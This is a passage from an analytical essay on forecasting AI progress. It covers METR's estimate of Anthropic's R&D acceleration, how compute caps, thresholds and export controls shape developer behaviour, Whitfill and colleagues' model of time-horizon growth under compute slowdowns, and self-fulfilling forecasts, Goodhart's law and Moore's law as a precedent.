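which is 2.5 when c is a third and 3 when c is a half. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup AI caused.

Better methods come from researchers and from the experimental compute they use to test ideas. If both matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so researchers need to be four to nine times as productive to double or triple it. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra puts the necessary gain today at perhaps tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said AI made them about 12 times faster. That is close to Cotra's figure, but staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

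Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that only labor sped up. Researchers who write code faster can run more experiments, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experimental compute is a separate quantity. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

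software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Suppose progress in methods runs at 2.5 times its old pace. Labor must then have become 5.3 times as productive if experimental compute stayed on its old path, but only 2.5 times as productive if experimental compute rose in step with labor. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is less than half. A quick calculation supports this, since 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

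METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because they may be measuring different effects. If Anthropic bought or reassigned chips because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, then in one sense AI caused the whole acceleration, including the part that came through the extra chips. Its direct effect, with experimental compute held fixed, would be less than half of the acceleration. An ordinary forecast needs the total effect, but a regulator who could limit experimental compute would need to know the direct effect.

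The same disagreement affects what the acceleration implies for the future. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links: better models do more research work, more research work raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He concludes that the first link is much stronger than he had thought. Because labor had sped up and compute had not, he also takes the twofold speedup as evidence against economists who expect a compute shortage to cancel most of the benefit of extra labor. If Tadepalli is right about experimental compute, the speedup is much weaker evidence against them. Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later and that an accelerating feedback loop "still could go either way".

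Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers have to take this conclusion largely on trust.

The assessment moderately favors Yudkowsky over Tyler. As Tyler said, software help had been part of the trend for years, but the trend at Anthropic still became steeper when AI took on far more of the work. The size of the change does not support the extreme version, in which computing speed becomes infinite within three years. Having a causal model also did not make the size easy to predict. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

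Attribution has practical consequences for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that the acceleration plausibly comes from AI and not from compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

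### Caps, thresholds and export controls

Laws that limit compute bring the critique back to its original form, in which a government changes the rules and companies adapt. A simple example shows how badly the old line can mislead. Suppose a developer divides 100 units of compute between training its main model and running experiments, and

capability = constant × training^0.6 × experiments^0.4

The best split is 60 units for training and 40 for experiments. If the developer keeps that split as its budget grows, past data will show capability rising in proportion to training compute. Suppose a government then caps training runs at 30 units. The old trend line predicts that capability will halve. But the developer can move the other 30 units to experiments, which then get 70, and capability falls by only 17%.

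The fitted slope was accurate for the years before training runs were capped. In those years, the developer routinely expanded its experiments as it increased training compute, so the slope combined the effects of both. The cap ended that practice.

A different response could make the old trend line too optimistic. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements in methods helped mainly at large scale. If that remains true, developers confined to small training runs would gain less from each new method, and a cap would slow algorithmic progress as well. In Lucas's example about household spending, the standard forecast could likewise be too high or too low, depending on the numbers.

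A legal threshold gives developers even more room to adapt. Under the European Union's AI Act, they face extra duties if they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations. To avoid these duties, a developer could train a smaller model on better data, or let the model use more compute when it answers questions, as reasoning models do. Even without evasion, a fixed threshold corresponds to greater capability as methods improve. If methods become six times as efficient each year, after two years a model trained with 10^25 operations can do what once took 36 times as many.

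There is little public evidence on whether developers keep training runs just below such limits. A cluster of models slightly under the threshold would suggest that they do, but outsiders have to estimate the compute behind most leading proprietary models, and errors of a factor of two would hide such a cluster.

Export controls have produced clearer responses. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, whose slower links kept them outside the rules until the government restricted them too a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s and wrote its own software to get around the slow links.

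These events show that suppliers and developers adapt, but not how much the controls slowed anyone down. DeepSeek had good reasons to save compute anyway, and nobody knows what it would have trained with unrestricted chips.

Tadepalli argues that if experimental compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, regulation should restrict that compute. With Greenblatt's exponents, AI that makes labor four times as productive speeds up research fourfold if experimental compute also grows fourfold, but only 2.1-fold if compute stays fixed. Holding compute fixed would therefore cut the pace of research by nearly half. But those exponents describe laboratories that could get more chips when they wanted them. Under a strict limit, researchers would choose their experiments more carefully and try to learn more from smaller ones, so the loss might be less.

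The effect of a legal cap could also depend on how long companies expect it to last, as was true of the tax credit. If they expect it to last a year, they have reason to keep their researchers, collect untested ideas and build data centers for the day it ends. Progress could then jump when the cap lifts. If they expect it to be permanent, more of that investment would go elsewhere. Lucas thought economists could predict how people would respond to a rule they understood and expected to continue, but had little hope of predicting responses to one-off measures. Most compute policy so far has been closer to a one-off measure.

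Sims's reply suggests that past trends are still some guide to the effects of small policy changes. Chip prices have risen and fallen before, so a modest tax on chips would probably have effects similar to those of past price changes. But a cap that cut training runs to a tenth of their planned size would be far outside anything in the data.

Prominent forecasts often leave such measures out. Lifland and colleagues assume that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Yudkowsky set aside the possibility that anyone would impede a self-improving AI. This is a reasonable way to describe one possible future, but an unconditional forecast also needs the chance that the condition fails. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 20% chance of happening. The overall probability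 is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

Past trends can inform the 60% but are much less useful for the 10%, which depends on how developers would behave under rules they have never faced.

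## A causal forecast of what happens if compute growth slows

Compute growth could slow even if no new law limits it, because larger projects take longer to build and lenders have become more cautious. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled what makes METR's time horizon grow, then worked out how slower compute growth would affect it, instead of simply extending the trend line into the future.

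### From compute to time horizon

They use four quantities that change over time:

- Y, the 50% time horizon in minutes
- C, training compute
- E, experimental compute
- A, algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much further each operation goes thanks to better methods

The product A × C is effective compute. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute and nothing else:

Y = F(A × C)

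In the model, F can have any smooth shape. A developer who doubles A gets the same time horizon as one who doubles C.

For algorithmic progress they borrow an equation from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which methods improve. Doubling experimental compute multiplies that speed by 2^λ. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as methods get better. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

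growth of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

If a company never added any experimental compute, A^β would keep rising and progress would fade. If experimental compute grows exponentially, the two effects reach a balance. The growth of A stays constant only when E^λ and A^β rise at the same rate, so that

growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of E

with growth measured on a logarithmic scale. Economists call this a steady state. It is stable because, if methods improve faster than this, ideas get harder to find faster than compute grows, and progress slows down again.

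Now let γ be the elasticity of the time horizon to effective compute, so that 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%. Then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's total R&D compute. C and E then grow at the same rate as the total, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

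Inside the brackets, the 1 is the effect of larger training runs and λ/β is the effect of running more experiments.

So far, γ could still change as models grow. To rule this out, Whitfill and colleagues bring in two observations: both the time horizon and R&D compute grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. If the two growth rates and λ/β are all constant, γ must be constant as well, which makes F a power law:

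Y = constant × (A × C)^γ

The coefficient on compute growth is then constant, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's growth rate. If compute's logarithmic growth rate halves, a horizon that doubled every 7 months will double every 14. If compute stops growing, the horizon eventually stops growing too.

That is a much more severe slowdown than the one on Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale, where a halt in training compute would remove nearly half the trend's slope. They treated better methods as a separate source of progress, whereas here those methods also depend on compute.

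### The test on Llama and Qwen

If developers keep the training recipe fixed and change only the compute, the logarithm of the time horizon should be linear in the logarithm of compute, with the same slope γ for every recipe. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained with nearly the same recipe. They ran METR's own tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

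This gave 30 data points. The regression used one slope for all of them and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906) over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

The points flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with the Chinchilla formula, replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same error. R² rose to 0.949, and γ was about 0.45. By this estimate, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if the methods stay the same. Plotting the two trend lines against each other had suggested 5.5 times.

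The test covers only F. Each family has only one recipe, so the data can't be used to test whether more experiments produce better recipes. That effect accounts for almost half of the predicted effect of compute (λ/β is about 0.95 in a separate estimate for OpenAI). Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that any theory with a constant γ would pass equally well, and they don't regard two families as decisive. Both families also predate the reasoning models that now have the longest horizons.

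Their estimate of algorithmic progress shows how loosely the data constrain the theory. Given γ, one can calculate how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed horizons, then subtract the growth in training compute. The remainder is about 3.5x a year, in line with other estimates, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9x to 37x.

### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plans

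To forecast, Whitfill and colleagues need only the ratio between the two past growth rates:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

They estimated the ratio from OpenAI's record, which is the longest. For the early years, they took spending from its nonprofit's tax filings and converted dollars into operations by guessing which chips OpenAI used, their price and how intensively it used them. Compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the ratio is close to one. Multiplying γ by 1 + λ/β gives 0.89, which is reassuringly close to that estimate.

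The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumes that operations per dollar will keep improving at the past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its past pace until 2028 and then slows. After 2030, the forecast holds growth at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030.

| Milestone | Straight trend | With the compute slowdown |
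|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 2029 | 2033 |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | | 7 years later than the trend |

The delay is longer at 80% reliability because models reach any given task length later at that standard, so more of the remaining progress falls after the slowdown. If the doubling time lengthens from 7 months to 21 at the start of 2028, each doubling after that date takes 14 months longer. A milestone two doublings away at that point arrives a little over two years late, and one six doublings away arrives seven years late.

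Whitfill and colleagues also published a web app that converts any path of compute or spending into a path for the time horizon.

### Research staff

The most contestable premise is that experimental compute is the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues defend it as plausible and convenient, and they relax it in an appendix by replacing E with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the number of human researchers. With α at 0.67, an estimate for OpenAI, the result becomes

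growth of Y = γ × (1.31 × growth of compute + 0.64 × growth of staff)

Halving compute growth while staff growth continues then cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. Researchers have two thirds of the weight in finding new methods, but the change is small because the equation depends on how fast each input grows, and OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6x a year. With the 2.3x that Tadepalli cites for the same company, the cut would be closer to 40%.

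The extension matters more if compute stops growing entirely but hiring continues at 1.6x a year. The horizon would then keep growing at about an eighth of its old pace and double roughly every five years. Whitfill and colleagues doubt that compute and hiring would diverge like this, because the same investment pays for chips and salaries.

The formula also assumes that extra researchers can make up for some of the missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how much they can in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, called those findings inconclusive.

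### Other premises

The proof that γ is constant depends on the time horizon having grown steadily, and it may not have. Epoch AI compared four measures of capability since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including METR's time horizon. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and older ones, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. If the horizon's growth sped up while compute kept growing at the same rate, then γ × (1 + λ/β), which the forecast takes as fixed, must have changed. The equations don't include one-time changes in method, so the forecast can't be defended by treating reasoning as one.

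Even if the power law held until 2025, it may not continue. The flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen data could be an early sign of diminishing returns, so Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve that lets γ fall as compute rises. This curve matched the data only slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, but it increased the forecast delay to one-week tasks from two years to seven. Thirty data points are too few to choose between two curves this similar.

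A and C are also interchangeable in the equations. Cunningham and colleagues note that this assumption can fail if new methods save more compute at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Slower growth in training compute would then slow AI progress more than the forecast predicts.

A company could reduce the effect of slower compute growth by changing how it divides its compute. Whitfill and colleagues show that a changing split has little effect on their result if the shares for experiments and training match their returns, which they consider plausible. But with λ/β at 0.95, the two shares would have to be nearly equal, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. From there, OpenAI could double its main training run by giving up one ninth of its experiments. This would immediately lengthen the horizon by about 37% and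 modestly slow later research. A forecast with fixed shares leaves out this option, though companies can use it only a few times.

The assumption of instant adjustment causes a smaller error. After compute growth slows, methods keep improving faster than their new steady-state rate for a while, because researchers still have ideas that need little compute relative to what they have. How quickly the gap closes depends on λ. If λ is 1 and compute growth suddenly halves from fivefold a year to 2.2-fold, progress falls at once to 74% of its old pace, then to 57% after a year and 53% after two. Companies also need months to turn new chips into a finished model, which would postpone the first effects of a slowdown a little further.

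### What happened in 2026

The forecast has the slowdown starting around 2028, so events in 2026 can't test its main claim. But it also implies that the time horizon will keep growing at its old pace until then if compute does. If the horizon doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, it would reach between ten and eleven hours by November 2026, well short of the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported on a harder set of tasks.

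R&D compute probably didn't grow fast enough for the equations to produce the latest doubling time of 3.6 months. It would have had to grow about tenfold a year, almost twice as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, estimates that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. If each dollar also buys 1.4 times as many operations every year, compute grows by 5.6x a year at Anthropic and 4.2x at OpenAI. These totals include compute for serving customers, so R&D compute could have grown somewhat faster or slower.

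If the 3.6-month doubling time lasted, models would reach one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) in the autumn of 2027. This is also an extrapolation, but it would put the milestone before the projected slowdown begins. The version with diminishing returns looks even worse, since 27 hours is already two thirds of a working week.

METR's assessment of Anthropic appears to contradict the equations more directly, because it found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled although growth in training compute had not sped up. But it tests the forecast only indirectly, because METR used an index of benchmark scores instead of the time horizon, and Whitfill and colleagues had estimated their ratio from data on OpenAI.

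Progress in the equations also depends on experimental compute, which Tadepalli thinks explains much of the acceleration. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year and λ/β were 0.95, experimental compute would have to grow about 70-fold a year to double the pace of progress by itself. Anthropic's spending grew far more slowly than that, so something else must have contributed if METR's central estimate is right.

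Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out the most obvious candidate. Their forecast is conditional on there being no "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without more hardware. They excluded that loop by assuming that labor doesn't limit research, but this assumption also excludes the much milder case in which AI helps researchers and speeds up progress by a limited amount. Anthropic's results so far resemble the milder case.

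Counting AI as extra staff in the appendix's formula gives a rough size for the effect. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive over a year, research labor would grow 16-fold instead of 1.6-fold. With compute growing fivefold, the formula gives progress about 1.6 times as fast, for as long as productivity keeps growing tenfold a year.

Reinforcement learning could also explain the change, without AI labor. nostalgebraist favors this explanation and notes that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's own acceleration in 2024. If so, the equations failed because they assume that ideas accumulate smoothly, and a single discovery can raise A much faster than that.

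### Putting AI labor into the equations

Cunningham and colleagues add the missing feedback loop. Its strength, s, is the product of three elasticities:

s = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better methods

If s is above one, progress keeps accelerating even when every outside input stays fixed. They put the return to research at about 1, because methods and research inputs had both grown roughly threefold a year. They use 6.5 for the response of capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With these values, the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

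There is little evidence on the actual figure. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. If that gain was spread evenly, productivity rose 9% with each point, which makes s a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the response has been rising. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration as "very loose" and does not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

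A loop weaker than one still speeds up progress. Their equations imply that, in the long run,

growth of effective compute = (growth without feedback) / (1 − s)

At s = 0.5, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, with the same growth in compute and staff. It is 3.3 times as fast at s = 0.7 and ten times as fast at s = 0.9. As long as s stays constant, the proportional rule still applies, so halving the growth of all outside inputs halves the growth of effective compute, though from a faster starting pace.

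A chip shortage would also restrict AI labor, because AI researchers run on chips. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools internally grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) quotes a remark from Tadepalli's post, in which one Anthropic employee felt "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". If that becomes the norm, compute could limit research more in 2028 than it did in 2024, and the premise that looked weakest in 2026 would become more accurate.

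Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the time horizon grows at a constant multiple of compute growth, instead of at a constant rate. This is an improvement for forecasting the effects of a chip shortage. But they estimated the multiple almost entirely from years in which AI did little research, when s was close to zero. Data from those years could not be used to measure what Haavelmo called the potential influence of AI labor, and the multiple will be too low for as long as AI's contribution keeps growing.

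## Forecasts that influence what they predict

Equations that link compute to AI progress usually leave out people's belief that progress will continue, though that belief may also cause progress. If investors buy more chips because they see a rising trend line, the published trend helps keep the line rising. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it describes or ruin the measure it depends on.

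### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton imagined a solvent bank in 1932. A rumor spreads that it can't pay its depositors, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, doesn't change the comet's orbit.

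A self-defeating forecast, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy", changes behavior so that the predicted event doesn't happen. For example, a forecast of a chip shortage may lead manufacturers to build enough plants to avoid one. Karl Popper called the influence of predictions on events the "Oedipus effect". *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) treats this concept as a rediscovery of Merton's idea.

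A simple formula covers both cases:

actual growth = g + b × (forecast growth − g)

Here g is the growth that would occur if nobody made a forecast, and b is the strength of people's response to the forecast. Suppose g is 20% and a well-known forecaster predicts 60%. If b is zero, growth is 20%. If b is 0.5, growth is 40%, and the forecaster looks half right. If b is −0.5, growth is zero.

If b is 1, any forecast comes true, so a forecast's success is not evidence that the forecaster understood anything. Merton warned that the prophet will still cite events as proof that he was right all along.

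We can test whether a belief is producing its own evidence by changing the belief or the behavior that follows from it. Many white trade unionists in Merton's time excluded Black workers on the grounds that they broke strikes. But exclusion left those workers with few jobs besides strikebreaking. When unions in some industries admitted them, strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared there. This change was close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it showed that exclusion caused the strikebreaking rather than the reverse.

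### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the law is about genuine regularities, which depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Goodhart's law is closely related to the Lucas critique.

A self-fulfilling or self-defeating forecast changes the event it predicts because people believe it. Goodhart's law instead describes a change in how well a measure tracks what it is supposed to measure. A benchmark's trend line could continue exactly as predicted while the scores became a less and less reliable guide to whether models can do useful work.

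Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways this can happen, which are easy to apply to benchmarks:

- **Regressional:** Choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If ability and luck vary equally, a model that scores ten points above average is on average only five points better.
- **Extremal:** The relation changes at unusual values. A test may separate weak models well but reveal little about models that answer nearly every question.
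- **Causal:** A developer raises the score in a way that doesn't affect ability, such as by training a model on the test's format.
- **Adversarial:** Someone with other goals exploits the measure. A company might tune its model to a test because it knows that customers choose models by their scores on it.

These problems can occur together. METR considered something similar when it suggested that Anthropic's competitors might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

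### How Moore's law became a schedule

In 1965, a magazine asked Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the industry's next ten years. He recalls in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) that he had only a few data points, from a single transistor in 1959 to a chip with about 60 components. The number of components had roughly doubled every year, so he extended that trend to 1975 and got about 60,000, though he never expected the prediction to be very precise.

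New chips stayed close to the line. In 1975, Moore, by then at Intel, worked out why. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, gives his breakdown of the growth since about 1960:

20 (larger chips) × 32 (smaller components) × 100 ("cleverness") ≈ 65,000

Cleverness meant better circuit design and less wasted space. Flamm points out that Moore's original forecast did not rely on smaller components, because Moore thought manufacturers could make bigger chips with existing methods. Moore's forecast was right for ten years, although he was partly wrong about what would sustain the trend.

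Moore judged that cleverness was nearly exhausted, because Intel's newest memory chips had no wasted space left. Cleverness had supplied almost half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two. He expected this change to come only after five years, because he thought the same memory chips would keep up the old pace until then. But the chips turned out to be too sensitive to radiation, and growth slowed at once. "I knew too much," Moore wrote. He had estimated the new rate well by analyzing the causes of growth, but got the date wrong because he relied on his inside knowledge of the chips.

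Moore's law gradually turned from a trend into a plan. Flamm argues that no law of physics required its pace and describes it through the 1980s as a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". Each company expected its rivals to introduce new chips on schedule, so it had to do the same, even if it would have earned more in an industry that moved at a different speed.

The industry then wrote the schedule down. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes a 1992 workshop, chaired by Moore, where about 200 people from companies, universities and government worked out what five generations of chips would require up to 2007. The next roadmap, in 1994, assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Many experts doubted it, but the participants could not agree on how progress would slow, so they kept the old rate. The US government used the roadmap to set research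 priorities, and SEMATECH, the industry's research consortium, adopted it as its strategic plan.

A shared schedule is useful because a new generation of chips needs many new machines and materials at the same time. A company that makes one of them gains little by finishing early if the others are late.

The roadmaps' effect on the pace is harder to measure. New generations, each with components half the area of the last, had arrived about every three years. In the 1990s, the interval fell to two years, which raised annual growth in density from 26% to 41%. Moore thought this happened because companies recognized the three-year pattern and tried to get ahead of it. Flamm agrees that announcing faster targets may have caused the acceleration, but he also mentions growing competition from South Korea and Taiwan and doubts that anyone can separate the two effects.

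Companies also ignored the roadmap when it suited them. The 1999 edition called for a return to a slower cycle, but the next generation came after two years. The schedule may have worked better as a minimum pace than as a target.

Several writers, including Mollick (2006) in *Establishing Moore's Law*, call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore himself as saying that it "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". But it doesn't quite fit Merton's definition, which requires a belief that starts out false. The 1965 forecast had been successful for a decade before the industry planned around it. Belief in the forecast helped continue a real trend, but only within limits. Shared expectations did not keep clock speeds rising after the mid-2000s, and the silicon wafers that chips are cut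 from never reached the 57 inches that another of Moore's extrapolations implied for 2000.

### The research effort behind the line

Keeping to the schedule became much more expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, write growth as

growth = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that doubling chip density at the usual pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore grew by nearly 7% a year over about 45 years, and productivity per researcher fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

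Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the conclusion that ideas had become harder to find. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling added vastly more components than the first, and it would be odd to expect the same number of researchers to achieve it. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", whose meaning depends on whether progress is measured in percentages or in components. But forecasters who extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart are predicting percentage growth, and that growth stayed constant only because the industry kept adding researchers.

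The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithmic progress gives a rough estimate of how density would have grown with a constant number of researchers. The estimate assumes that density doubled 20 times over 40 years while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, and that progress is proportional to research effort. With no growth in researchers, density would have doubled only about nine times, and by the end each doubling would have taken nearly eight years.

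A smooth line is therefore good evidence that an industry progressed at a steady rate, but it doesn't show whether the effort needed was constant or growing, or whether the industry could afford more. Chip companies could increase research by 7% a year for decades because their sales also grew. AI companies have expanded their staff and training compute far faster, at rates nobody could sustain for nearly as long.

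### What investment reveals about expectations

AI companies don't have a shared roadmap, but expectations can still affect progress through investment. Investors who expect better models pay for more compute. The compute helps produce better models, which encourages investors to pay for more.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, tried to work backward from spending to beliefs. They added up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

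| Year | Capital spending | As a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (company forecasts) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The shares are approximate because the companies also spend outside the United States. Still, the share quadrupled in four years, and at that rate it would reach 38% by 2034.

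Wachter and Wachter infer what managers believe by assuming that companies own as much AI equipment as they can use profitably. In their model, if productivity in AI rises by a factor m, companies want m times as much equipment. About a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to maintain a stock worth $155 billion / 0.25, or $620 billion.

Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, companies have to replace worn-out equipment and also expand the stock to its new size:

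total spending = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m)

The total in the data is $2,452 billion, so m is about 2.7. Managers are spending as if AI had made the sector 2.7 times as productive, and the investment will lose money if it hasn't.

The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. No company has given formal guidance for 2027, which accounts for 44% of the total. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, m would fall to 2.4. The 2022 figure also includes Amazon's warehouses and other ordinary investment. If half of that figure had nothing to do with AI and stayed constant, m would rise to about 4.4.

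Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method can show what managers believe but not that those beliefs are right. The spending could be a bubble, as it was when companies laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. It could also be a race in which every company builds enough for a market that only one of them can win. To test the possibility of a race, they repeated the calculation assuming each company expected to be the only survivor. The results ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so a race alone does not remove the implied jump in productivity.

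Their forecasts of economic growth by 2030 are more speculative. They assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, which leads to total extra GDP growth of about 5%, 20% or 58%. They chose 50% because it represents maximum uncertainty, so their odds for these outcomes come from an assumption rather than from spending data.

Capital spending is also weak support for a trend line in capabilities. If managers raised their budgets because they saw the same trend line, a forecaster who cites both counts one piece of evidence twice.

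### Whether developers plan around trend lines

There is good evidence that developers use scaling laws to design training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues used them to choose Chinchilla's size and the amount of text to train it on, but they took the compute budget as given. A scaling law can show how much a model's error will fall if a company spends ten times as much, but not whether the improvement is worth the money.

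The evidence that such curves determine total budgets is much weaker. In IBM's *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'*, the journalist Karen Hao says that OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever thought a large enough neural network with enough data would develop humanlike intelligence, while chief executive Sam Altman saw exponential scaling as the fastest way to dominate the field. This makes it plausible that expected progress influenced OpenAI's spending, but it is a journalist's account of people's motives and doesn't describe a rule for setting budgets.

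In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, Storm (2025) presents the whole industry's investment as a bet that more data and chips will lead to superintelligence. But Storm is a critic who expects the bet to fail, and companies also have more ordinary reasons to buy chips, such as serving existing customers.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the pace of AI progress, so the slope of a benchmark index can affect what the company must do. Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target, is a reason for caution. METR's estimate of how much AI progress had accelerated depended heavily on its assumptions, so a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could look for a measure that showed slower progress. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has done so.

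Forecasts may influence when companies release models, but this is conjecture. A company might rush a release to stay on a well-known trend line, as chip companies did with new generations of memory, or delay it until the model was above the line. Either practice would make progress look smoother than the research behind it. But competition and the time needed for safety tests could explain the same release dates.

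### Whether the loop makes the trend more reliable

The history of Moore's law might suggest that an AI trend becomes safer to extrapolate once enough people believe in it. This is true only while they continue to believe. Suppose that

spending growth = b × expected growth + (1 − b) × growth that demand supports

and that investors expect whatever happened last year. Spending has been growing by 60% a year, in line with demand. Now compare a bad year for demand, in which customers would support growth of only 10%, with a scare that cuts investors' expectations to 10% while demand stays strong.

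| Strength of belief (b) | Growth after a bad year for demand | Growth after a scare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 20% |

When belief has a strong influence, a bad year for demand hardly shows on the trend line, but a scare does far more damage, and the damage lasts. With b at 0.8, growth recovers to only 28% in the second year and 34% in the third, even though customers wanted 60% throughout. If demand falls permanently, strong belief also keeps companies overbuilding for years.

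In AI, a scare could last longer than in this example. Less spending would mean less compute and therefore slower progress in models, which would seem to confirm the doubts.

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) examines when optimism has lasting effects. In the model, AI shifts income toward the owners of capital, who save more of it than workers do. Their savings eventually lower interest rates, which makes it worthwhile to keep a large stock of AI capital. The economy can therefore settle in either a low-capital or a high-capital state. Investors who price assets rationally will not fund the move from low to high, but investors can fund it during a period of excessive optimism.

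If optimism fades before the capital stock crosses a certain threshold, the economy returns to the low state. If it fades afterward, share prices fall, but Caballero expects the capital to remain. In the January version of the paper, Caballero put more emphasis on the danger that a loss of confidence could cause a self-fulfilling crash.

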